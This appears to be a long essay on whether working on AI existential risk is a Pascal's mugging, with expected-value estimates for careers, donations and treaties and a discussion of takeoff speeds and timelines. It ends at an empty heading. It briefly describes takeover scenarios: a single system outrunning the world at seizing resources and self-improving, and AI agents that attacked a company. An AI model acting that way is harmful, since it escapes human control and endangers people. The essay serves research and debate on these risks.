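Many people call work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging, even though a 5% risk is not tiny. Some are responding to the claim that the number of future lives would justify the work at any odds. Others argue, more convincingly, that one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be tiny however likely the catastrophe is.

### A mugger who has read the research

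Bostrom's mugger claims magic powers, which gives his victim an easy reason to doubt him. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who needs no magic.

A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger hands over extracts from research on existential risk, and the descendant accepts Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. The stranger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He adds that the brewery that makes the pub's ale also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine, and that it is £2 short on its electricity bill.

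Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real. If it is, he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that his £2 would save the vaccine. So d is 10⁻¹⁵, and d × L is ten lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from something else, which cuts the pint's value to a tenth of a life. The mugger calls this 200 days, though on his own figure of 20,000 days in a life it should be 2,000. Either amount is far more than the ten or so days of life that £2 would save through a malaria charity, at $5,000 per life, so Pascal buys the pint.

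The mugger then warns Pascal that he will keep facing the same problem whenever his choices might affect the future of humanity. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put a political leader in a rash mood. He hopes that these risks cancel out, but they are very unlikely to do so exactly, so he will have to decide where to shop based on the effect on the risk of human extinction.

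Balfour's story is about existential risk in general, but it is easy to adapt to AI. A stranger could say that £2 will pay for the last page of a paper that changes an AI engineer's mind. This is a strong form of the accusation of Pascal's mugging because the victim supplies all the credences himself and the facts about the future come from serious authors.

The mugging depends on a very long future. In Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk of extinction every century, the pint would save about five billion lives if it worked. Its expected value would be about two hours of life, so Pascal should give his £2 to the malaria charity instead.

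### A threshold for plausibility

Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), tries to exclude far-fetched stories by counting only plausible risks. The chemist Otto Rossler went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would make a black hole. Leben suggests that this fear may fall below the threshold of plausibility while the fear of AI does not. For risks above the threshold, he reasons as Pascal did that a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Since the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss and AI might plausibly cause it, he concludes that the risks of building AI outweigh anything it could do for us.

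The threshold excludes Balfour's pint, but it doesn't fix the reasoning. For risks above the threshold, a 2% chance and a 90% chance still lead to the same decision. A precaution that removes almost none of the risk also looks as good as one that removes nearly all of it.

Leben finds all three premises credible but still argues for building AI. Humanity might die out because it did *not* build AI, if it faced some other threat that only a superintelligent system could have stopped. He considers this plausible too, so there is an infinite loss on each side and the two cancel. That leaves the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, as the reason to build it.

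The risk of dying out without AI doesn't simply cancel the risk of dying out because of it, for the same reason that rival gods don't simply cancel in Pascal's wager. If extinction is a very large finite loss rather than an infinite one, a 1% chance of dying out without AI only partly offsets a 5% chance of dying out because of it. Delaying AI by mistake would also be easier to correct than building it by mistake, because humanity might still have time to build it after discovering the need.

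### God's coin

The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that the probability of doom from AI is much too high for the label to fit. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working in AI safety put the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10%, 20%, 50% or sometimes 99%, and that none of them said one in a sextillion. Its writer would guess about 1%, which is roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail. If a library gave away ice cream one day a week and you had forgotten which day, nobody would call it Pascalian to drop in and check on a one-in-seven chance.

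The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks this reply fails. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), he imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven (heads) or hell (tails). A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think he has a one-in-a-bajillion chance of being able to do it, but he points out that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When you accuse him of a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

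Nobody should give him the wallet. Although p is 50%, the offer is a mugging because d is tiny. The same is true in Balfour's pub, where Pascal's £2 would have only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the plague even if he knew for certain that it was coming. The ice cream example doesn't show the difference between p and d, because anyone who turns up on the right day gets the ice cream.

Some readers thought Thornley was attacking a straw man, since the people they knew who wouldn't donate to AI safety doubted their own ability to affect the outcome. He replied that this doubt was the right thing to argue about. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety likewise thinks the best version of the Pascal's mugging accusation is that a typical person can do little to influence the risk.

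Thornley believes the chance is large enough. He writes that the outcome is still undecided and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

This is weaker support than it sounds. A chance can easily be higher than one in a bajillion, and many people are four steps from a president, some of whom want him to do the opposite. Suppose a message has a 1% chance of getting through each of the four steps, and that a persuaded president would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Then d is one in ten billion, which is worth 0.8 of a life if L is the eight billion people now alive. Saving 0.8 of a life through a malaria charity would cost about $4,000, so the message is worth spending an afternoon on. For a presidential adviser, whose message has to get through only one step, d is one in 10,000, which is worth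 800,000 lives. Thornley is right that these odds are very different from the stranger's, but he addresses his claim to every reader, and readers' chances may differ by a factor of a million.

### A treaty, an institute and one mathematician

Another objection to Thornley is that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society should do, not whether one person should change jobs. He accepted that the usual reply works there, because it is safe to assume that governments could do something about a large risk. Narayanan and Kapoor might dispute even that, since they expect restrictions on AI to make extinction more likely. But if a treaty cut a 5% risk by a tenth, d would be 0.005 and the treaty would save 40 million lives in expectation. The case for such a treaty does not rely on tiny probabilities, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it does not need to count future generations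 either.

Research is a less direct way to reduce the risk. According to Gowers, Tsimerman admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could by improving the theory, especially in the short term. But he wants everyone to help, including mathematicians.

Gowers's figure of over eight million expected lives assumes that mathematicians can lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody has shown that they can. They would have to remove a fiftieth of the risk if the baseline is 5%, or a tenth if it is 1%, and a tenth is a large reduction for one profession to achieve.

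If Tsimerman's institute achieved the whole reduction and its 1,000 mathematicians contributed equally, each would have lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives in expectation. But that is an average, and someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more mathematician would add. She would probably add less, because the others will already have taken the most promising problems. If somebody equally good would otherwise have done her job, she would add almost nothing.

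#### When the work makes things worse

A commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that the stranger in the alley at worst does nothing, while work on AI safety might cause the catastrophe it aims to prevent. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should take this into account.

Work on AI risk could do harm in several ways. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* raises the concern that researchers tend to speak well of their colleagues and possible employers, which can give decision-makers a false sense of safety. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, has suggested that one of the biggest effects of the worry about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

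The student who made that estimate had left out the possibility that safety research does harm, and suggested correcting for this by assuming a 90% chance that the research helps and a 10% chance that it does equal harm. The table applies this assumption and two more pessimistic ones to the earlier examples, counting only people alive now.

| | No chance of harm | 10% chance | 40% chance | 55% chance |
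|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 40 million lives saved | 32 million | 8 million | 4 million lost |
| All 1,000 mathematicians | 8 million saved | 6.4 million | 1.6 million | 800,000 lost |
| One mathematician | 8,000 saved | 6,400 | 1,600 | 800 lost |

A modest chance that work on AI risk does harm hardly weakens the case for it, but if that chance is close to one half, the case fails. Larger stakes don't change this, because they increase the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

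*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) says that some people's work is probably harmful on balance, but that everyone disagrees about whose. That disagreement gives people good reason to doubt their own work, even if they think the field does good overall. The commenter who believes that past research did harm would advise people against starting a career in AI safety until they can explain what went wrong and how they will avoid repeating it. This seems fair, since someone who can't explain this has little basis for choosing between the columns of the table.

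### Is it worth a career?

Another of Thornley's readers asked how large the chance has to be before someone should give up a career for it, rather than just take an easy precaution like wearing a seatbelt. A chance can be far too large to count as a Pascal's mugging and still be too small to justify forty years of work.

Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible has to compare a career in AI risk with the good she could do in another one. If in the other career she would give $20,000 a year to malaria charities for 40 years, she would save about 160 people. Counting only people now alive, her work on AI risk would match that if it lowered the probability of human extinction by about two in 100 million.

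| Estimate | Reduction from one career | Expected lives saved, people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* | 2 or 3 in 100 million | About 200 |
| Gowers's figure, shared among 1,000 people | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
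| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 10 to 49 in a million | 80,000 to 390,000 |

All of these are millions of times larger than the chance in Balfour's pub. They also range from half of what the career needs to more than 2,000 times as much, and they are based on very little evidence. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, which calls a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk a "microdoom", also includes an estimate that assumes 350 people together lower the risk by ten percentage points. Dividing that reduction by 350 gives an average of 286 microdooms each. Estimates of the field's current size range from 1,100 to 2,000 people. With 2,000 people, the same assumption gives 50 microdooms each.

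*Estimates of the expected utility gain* gives a low and a middle estimate, which together took a couple of hours to produce. The low estimate is that a researcher saves about one life per year of work, which is slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to charity. The middle estimate is that she saves a life every five minutes.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* is more detailed. Its author, a first-year university student choosing a career, concluded that entering the field would do as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. That figure counts 90 billion present and future people, and would fall to about $450,000 if it included only those alive now. He also used 0.75% as a group of forecasters' estimate of the risk when their estimate was 25%, and correcting this would raise the result about thirtyfold. He now endorses the post only as an illustration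 of what sceptical assumptions imply. Nobody has measured the most important input, which is how much the risk falls each time the total amount of safety research doubles, so he used 5%, the low end of a range suggested in a forum comment.

One person in these discussions thought that a career in AI safety might avert 50 microdooms (a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of doom), but still considered it Pascalian. He wouldn't devote his life to a religion at those odds, even for an infinite reward. Another replied that 50 in a million is one in 20,000, and that people would enter a lottery at those odds if the prize were worth more than the tickets. But a lottery ticket costs little. Someone may reasonably spend an evening a week on a long shot but refuse to spend her life on it, because she knows she will almost certainly make no difference.

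#### Small shares of a large effort

That refusal becomes a problem if everyone makes it. According to a summary of her paper on tiny probabilities, Petra Kosonen compares work on existential risk to launching many defences against an asteroid, each of which will probably fail. Suppose there are a million rockets, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. The chance of survival is above 99.99% if they all launch, but everyone dies if each operator ignores her rocket because its chance is so small.

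A commenter on the summary asks why one operator should care what the whole group could achieve, since she controls only her own rocket. If she knows that the other 999,999 operators will launch, her launch lowers the probability of disaster by less than one in a billion. If she knows that none of them will, her launch lowers it by one in 100,000. The commenter is right that she should consider only the difference her own choice makes, but this affects the size of d and is no reason to treat a small d as zero.

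The summary also mentions that the naturalist Buffon was willing to ignore chances below one in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day. By his standard, none of Gowers's 1,000 mathematicians should join the institute they could form, even though it is worth having.

Kosonen supposes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next century and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce that risk by a hundredth. A $10,000 donation then lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten billion. This saves an expected 0.8 lives among people now alive, while the same money given to a malaria charity would save about 2.5. The malaria charity is better unless future people count or the risk is higher. If the risk is 1%, the donation to AI safety saves an expected eight lives. Neither answer depends on a special rule about small probabilities.

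### What voting can and cannot show

Voters also have a tiny chance of making a difference, yet few people call voting a Pascal's mugging. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, estimates that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-ten-million chance of swinging the result. He guesses that a talented person who devotes her life to preventing a global catastrophe has a chance of success ten or a hundred times smaller, but that the benefit would be far larger. Her chance would then be between one in a million and one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, that is equivalent to saving between 8,000 and eight of them in expectation.

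Wiblin's comparison shows that a small chance of a large benefit isn't always a mugging. It gives much less support to his estimate for existential risk, because a voter can calculate her odds. In one simple model, which Lewis explains in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, the chance of casting the decisive vote is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. With 150 million voters and a k of 10, the chance is one in 15 million. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, the vote has a total expected value to them of about $2,300, and voting takes perhaps an hour.

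Analysts can estimate k from polls and test the model against thousands of past elections, some of which ended in a tie. They can't do this for AI. Nobody knows how many researchers, papers or laws would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, so nothing corresponds to n. A voter may be wrong about which candidate is better, but she knows that her vote will add one to that candidate's total, whereas a safety researcher may not know whether her work raises or lowers the risk.

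A commenter on Wiblin's essay worried that some people who ask for money to save the world are frauds or narcissists, and proposed funding only those with hard-to-fake achievements in mathematics or computer science. Tsimerman easily passes that test because he has a Fields Medal, but the medal does not show that mathematics will make AI safer.

Lewis thinks weak evidence is a reason to reduce an estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then act on what remains. If we reduce the estimate for Gowers's 1,000 mathematicians a thousandfold, each saves eight people instead of 8,000. A mathematician could do as much for people now alive by keeping her old job and giving $1,000 a year to a malaria charity for 40 years.

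## Choosing between a likely scenario and one where effort counts for more

Someone who decides to work on AI risk still has to choose which future to prepare for. AI might improve gradually over decades, or one system might leap far ahead of all others within weeks, and work that would help in one case may be useless in the other. Many people in the field think they should prepare for the future in which their work would matter most, even if they expect a different one.

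*Leverage* is how much good a unit of effort does if a given scenario is real. To compare two scenarios, a person multiplies each one's probability by the leverage of her work in it.

Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance to gradual progress and a 10% chance to a sudden leap, and thinks her work won't matter in the remaining 30% of cases. If progress is gradual, thousands of other people will have time to work on the problem, so a year of her work aimed at that scenario would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. If there is a sudden leap, hardly anyone else will have prepared, so a year of work aimed at that scenario would lower the probability by ten in a million. Counting the eight billion people now alive, a year spent preparing for gradual progress saves 0.6 × 8,000, or 4,800, lives in expectation. The table shows how the comparison changes as the effect of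 a year's work on the sudden scenario falls.

| Reduction in risk if the leap happens | Expected lives saved by preparing for it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 8,000 | Sudden leap |
| 6 in a million | 4,800 | Equal |
| 3 in a million | 2,400 | Gradual progress |

The sudden leap is a sixth as likely as the other scenario, so it deserves priority only if the researcher's work would do more than six times as much good there.

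In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney applies the same reasoning to *timelines*, meaning how long it will be before AI transforms the world. The timeline someone should prepare for can then depend on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. If she thinks it unlikely, she may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually soon, so she should prepare for that. If she thinks we are almost certainly doomed, she may see a chance of survival only if AI arrives late, so she should prepare for that instead.

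### The case for preparing for a fast takeoff

An early version of the argument concerned *takeoff*, the period between AI that is roughly as capable as a human and AI that is far more capable. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) call takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would probably turn out better. Safety researchers would have time to study the kind of system they had to control, which could make their work several times more valuable. The public would also see the danger coming, as it has with climate change, and the world might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. In a fast takeoff, humanity would have to rely mostly on work that researchers had already finished. They concluded that safety researchers should generally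 concentrate on fast takeoffs, because extra work would make more difference there.

Suppose each doubling of total safety work lowers the risk by the same amount. If a slow takeoff would bring a hundred times as much work as a fast one, one more year of research would do a hundred times as much good in a fast takeoff. A researcher who believed this would prepare for a fast takeoff even if she thought a slow one fifty times as likely.

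A commenter asked whether the argument depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is so hard that a rushed effort would fall far short, slightly more research won't save anyone in a fast takeoff, and effort counts for more in a slow one. Another commenter thought this should change the answer only modestly, because nobody has strong evidence of how hard the problem is. That lack of evidence is as good a reason not to rely on a factor of a hundred as it is not to assume that the problem is hopeless in a fast takeoff.

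Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, since the strategy might change how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example was AI modelled on the brain, which some safety advocates had opposed building because it would be hard to understand and control, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But a system that nobody understands might also be slow to improve itself, making a slow takeoff more likely.

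This could reverse the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one, and that a fast takeoff has a 10% chance. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If developers use the brain-like design, the risk in a fast takeoff rises to 60%, but the chance of a fast takeoff halves to 5%. The total risk falls to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 7.8%. Anyone who considered only fast takeoffs would see the risk rise from 50% to 60% and reject the safer design.

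### If foom is unlikely

*Foom* is an extreme kind of fast takeoff in which one initially small AI system rapidly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Robin Hanson had debated it with Yudkowsky for years and thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did. In 2017 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk at that time, so anyone who thinks foom is unlikely should see much less value in working on the risk now.

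Hanson began by noting that firms, cities and nations are more powerful than any individual, and in many ways smarter, yet none has destroyed the world. Their owners have good reasons to keep control of them, and when one goes wrong, other people can restrain it through law, competition, social norms and politics. Hanson saw no reason the same methods could not restrain AI systems, as long as no system is stronger than everyone else combined.

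Foom would remove that protection. In Hanson's description, a small team finds a big improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved system helps the team find several more. Within hours or months, the system is better than the rest of the world put together at stealing resources or making itself smarter. By then nobody can restrain it, so safety depends on how the team designed it at the start. Hanson stressed that this scenario requires a single small team to outrun all the others, and that machines could become much smarter than people, even soon, without that happening.

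Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also gave reasons to wait if foom is unlikely. People will know more about AI later, and resources they save now will have grown. He compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. Foom would be an exception because it could happen without warning. If the average wait were 200 years but AI could arrive all at once in any year, the chance for next year would be half a percent, which he considered high enough to justify doing something. But he expected AI to come from many small advances, so people would see it approaching.

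Hanson's case for waiting is weaker now than when he made it. He thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and that useful safety work usually requires concrete designs. Researchers in 2026 have such designs, and some of the agents built from them have attacked a company. By Hanson's own standard, much of the work is no longer premature, however unlikely foom may be. His argument about law and competition doesn't depend on timing and is harder to answer, but it would fail if many AI systems that nobody fully controls gradually took over the institutions that are supposed to restrain them.

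Hanson and the 2014 essay reach different conclusions, but both hold that early work matters most if takeoff is sudden. If a person lowers her credence in a sudden takeoff from 10% to 1%, the value of preparing for it falls tenfold, as Hanson says. Preparing for it may still be the best thing for an AI safety researcher to work on, because effort could count for a hundred times less in a slow takeoff. But it may no longer be better than working on an entirely different problem, which is the comparison Hanson had in mind.

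#### Garfinkel's discomfort

The researcher Ben Garfinkel also doubts the classic arguments for sudden AI catastrophe. When someone on an online forum asked him what his doubts implied for research priorities, he said it was at least plausible that researchers should focus on "brain-in-a-box-ish" scenarios, in which a single system makes a sudden leap, even though these are relatively unlikely.

Garfinkel's reason depends on how easily people could solve the problem, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord's depends on how many people would be working on it. If AI progresses gradually, Garfinkel worries more about political instability and about the world getting permanently stuck in a bad condition. Preventing that might require international institutions far stronger than any that have ever existed, and perhaps no amount of research could create them. But keeping a single AI system under control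 is at least partly a technical problem, so enough research would probably solve it, even if that takes a very large amount.

He added that he had "some not-fully-worked-out discomfort" with this conclusion. He was more confident that people should put more effort into finding out how likely the other risks are and how much anyone can do about them.

His discomfort seems reasonable. Even if enough research would solve a problem, that may be a thousand times more research than anyone will do. A political problem can also look hopeless partly because few people have tried to solve it. If that is true of the gradual scenario, someone who follows the rule will keep avoiding work on it because of an estimate, which nobody has seriously checked, of how much their effort would help.

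### Short, medium and long timelines

Many people who work on AI safety concentrate on short timelines, where advanced AI arrives soon, because few others would have time to prepare and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026). They compared three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research without people: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

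They pointed out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise be good. If s is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and v is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, the expected value of the future is s × v. (A future after a takeover counts as zero.) There are two ways to increase it:

- *Takeover impact* is the increase in s multiplied by v.
- *Trajectory impact* is the increase in v multiplied by s. For example, someone might prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, or help a society reason better.

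MacAskill and Taylor each estimated v by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on good outcomes in the rows above it. In each cell of the table, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
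| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They think their values through well and reach good compromises | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than if it does in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it does in 2045. The 90% looks too high, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces her estimate of the difference from 93% to 75%.

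MacAskill and Taylor think early futures have low value mainly because AI would improve too fast for institutions to react, so a few people might seize power. They think late ones have low value because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else if the date is 2027, 30% if it is 2035 and 50% if it is 2045. If China gains one, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that power becomes extremely concentrated.

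But the first row accounts for little of the difference between 2027 and 2035. It raises the value of the future by only 5% in Taylor's estimate and 8% in MacAskill's. Most of the difference comes from the last two probabilities, which concern people's values and how well they reflect on them. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection.

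#### Why researchers and funders get different answers

A person who wants to prevent a takeover has to weigh the extra value of the 2035 future against how much she could reduce the risk in each scenario. If she could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

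MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this. They can start work immediately, and few other people could join them before the end of 2027. They also have influence at the companies that lead AI development today, and those companies may have fallen behind by 2035. (Governments may also have taken over AI projects by then.)

Donors have the opposite problem. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because there would be too few skilled people and too little time to train more. With eight more years, donors could found organisations and expand them gradually. They might also have longer to hire AI systems that are as capable as human researchers but still under control. With enough money, they could employ as many of these systems as the work required. MacAskill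 and Taylor therefore think donors should concentrate on a scenario in which full automation arrives closer to 2035.

Waiting also gives the effective altruism movement time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor report that the community has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued for eight years, its resources would be between two and six times as large. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to notice the danger, so the best opportunities might already be gone.

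For people who want to improve the future rather than prevent an AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on long timelines, such as AI arriving in 2045. Work to improve the future is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later. They don't know whether improving the future would be easier or harder by then.

MacAskill and Taylor consider only leverage here, deliberately leaving out how likely each date is. If a researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, preparing for 2027 is the better choice only if she could lower the risk by at least about 2.6 to 3 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one.

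Forethought labels the analysis a rough research note, and MacAskill and Taylor warn that if they had made their estimates on a different day, they could easily have found the future to be most valuable on short timelines. Before they began, they expected it to be most valuable on long ones. They consider their main contribution the point that v matters as well as s. Their estimates of v for 2027 differ by a factor of about five, mostly because MacAskill has a much stricter idea of what counts as good enough values. This factor largely cancels when each compares one date with another, which is why they reach similar percentages. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because they discussed the arguments with each other.

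### Spreading the effort

The rule identifies the best scenario for one more person to work on, which may not be the best one for everyone to work on. Suppose 160 researchers all accept the credences from the first example, 60% for gradual progress and 10% for a sudden leap. The sudden leap has ten times the leverage when equal numbers of people work on each scenario, and a scenario's leverage halves whenever the number of people working on it doubles. The researchers do best if 100 of them prepare for the sudden leap and 60 for gradual progress, at which point one more person would do equally well in either group. If all 160 prepared for the sudden leap, the first to switch to gradual progress would do far more good there.

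Someone choosing what to work on therefore needs to know what everyone else is doing. Ord co-wrote the 2014 essay that favoured work on fast takeoffs, and in *Broad Timelines* (2026) he still thinks that governments, academics and the public do too little to prepare for AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may now be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it. He hasn't necessarily changed his mind about the principle, since extra work on a scenario achieves less as more people prepare for it.

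Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now. On that view, slow projects can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. He adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quicker work. He guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains her best option about half the time after she allows for AI timelines.

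Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance that it will within five. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be useful if AI arrives later, but thinks work aimed at long timelines is less likely to help if AI arrives early.

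When work helps in several scenarios, a person should add up its value across all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the researcher in the first example could instead study how to detect deception in AI systems. That would lower the risk by six in a million if there is a sudden leap, and by 0.8 in a million if progress is gradual. It is not the best preparation for either, but its total value is 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 1.08 in a million, slightly more than the 1.0 from preparing only for the sudden leap.

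Greenblatt's point supports planning for short timelines first and changing direction if AI arrives slowly. MacAskill and Taylor agree that researchers who come together on an urgent problem can later move to another. But people can't put off all the work that would help in that case. A safety community in China, for example, would probably take many years to build.

### Guessing at leverage

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, gives an example in which leverage decides whether someone should take a master's degree. The student would miss two years of policy work, in 2027 and 2028, and would then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Following Greenblatt, tlevin assumes that 15% of the important decisions about AI will happen before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. The degree costs the student her influence over the 15%, and gains her 40% of 45%, which is 18%. She should take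 the degree.

tlevin then supposes that work has three times as much leverage if it comes before 2029, when few other people are trying to help. The two years she would miss now count as 45 instead of 15, so she should skip the degree and start work.

The decision changes once the multiplier goes above 1.2. tlevin adapted the figure of three from a slightly different question in an internal survey, and admits that figures like this could be totally wrong. The student's choice depends at least as much on this multiplier as on timelines, which she may have spent months studying.

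Hanson has a more general version of this worry. He thinks people should explore future scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". Once they have studied a scenario closely, they can adjust their effort, but only cautiously. To judge its importance, they have to multiply its consequences by their influence at every step, and all of these are uncertain. His rule may waste effort on likely scenarios in which nobody can help, but it makes it less likely that one inflated guess about influence will lead everybody to choose the same scenario. That is a danger when people compare many rough estimates and choose the highest.

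### Planning for a scenario without believing in it

In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a losing player may have only a few cards left in the deck that could save her. Good players call these cards their "outs", and plan as if they will draw one. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends the same attitude to people who think AI will probably kill everyone. The player knows she will probably lose, but planning for any other draw is pointless because she would lose anyway.

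Ladish was answering Yudkowsky's warning that people facing terrible odds start to assume whatever would allow their plans to work. Ladish agrees that his own advice carries this risk. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once, and added that after a couple of times "you're just living in a fantasy world". The arithmetic supports the warning. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, all three will hold less than 1% of the time. The plan would need more than 100 times the leverage to match one that works in every case.

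Other commenters objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who mistakes the one solution she can think of for the only one may take risks that ruin better chances she hasn't noticed. Ladish thinks people should therefore spend much of their time looking for outs. He defends working on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts are unlikely to be ready in time, which seems right as long as the person keeps those odds in mind.

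People who hear about a plan can also mistake it for a forecast. According to Ord, *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate how AI might arrive early, but many media outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, now thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at almost every mental task, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. Ord fears that if 2027 passes without incident, the public will dismiss everyone who warned about AI. In 2019, Hanson raised a similar worry that people would learn to treat such warnings as false alarms before the danger became acute.

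This damage would occur in the scenarios where AI arrives later, so it belongs in the calculation. Suppose the researcher preparing for a sudden leap also publicly warns that it is imminent. If progress turns out to be gradual, officials stop listening, and her year of work raises the risk by one in a million. The value of preparing for the leap then falls from 1.0 in a million to 0.4 in a million (0.1 × 10 − 0.6 × 1), and she would do better to prepare for gradual progress, which is worth 0.6 in a million.

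## What precaution costs, and when it is justified without a probability

A researcher who prepares for the wrong scenario wastes a year of her own time, while a government that halts AI development unnecessarily may deprive people of medicine that would have saved their lives. Most proposed precautions against AI catastrophe would, if mistaken, do an amount of harm between these two.

Research is the cheapest. It costs money, an estimated $50 million worldwide in 2020, and whatever else the researchers could have done.

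Outside audits demand more of a developer, which has to show unreleased models to outsiders, wait for the results and accept some risk of leaks. In return, it learns more about how dangerous its models are. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines a system whose chance of killing everyone could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. The system's chance of failing a safety test is the same as its chance of killing everyone. Before the test, the average risk is 50%. It falls to about 20% if the system passes and rises to about 80% if it fails. Even a crude test can therefore be worth a delay of some weeks, but Bostrom adds that its value depends on whether the people in charge will let the result change their decision.

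A developer that delays a release loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. An international halt would have the greatest drawbacks, because everyone would wait longer for any benefits AI can bring, and governments would need inspectors with enough power to catch cheats.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

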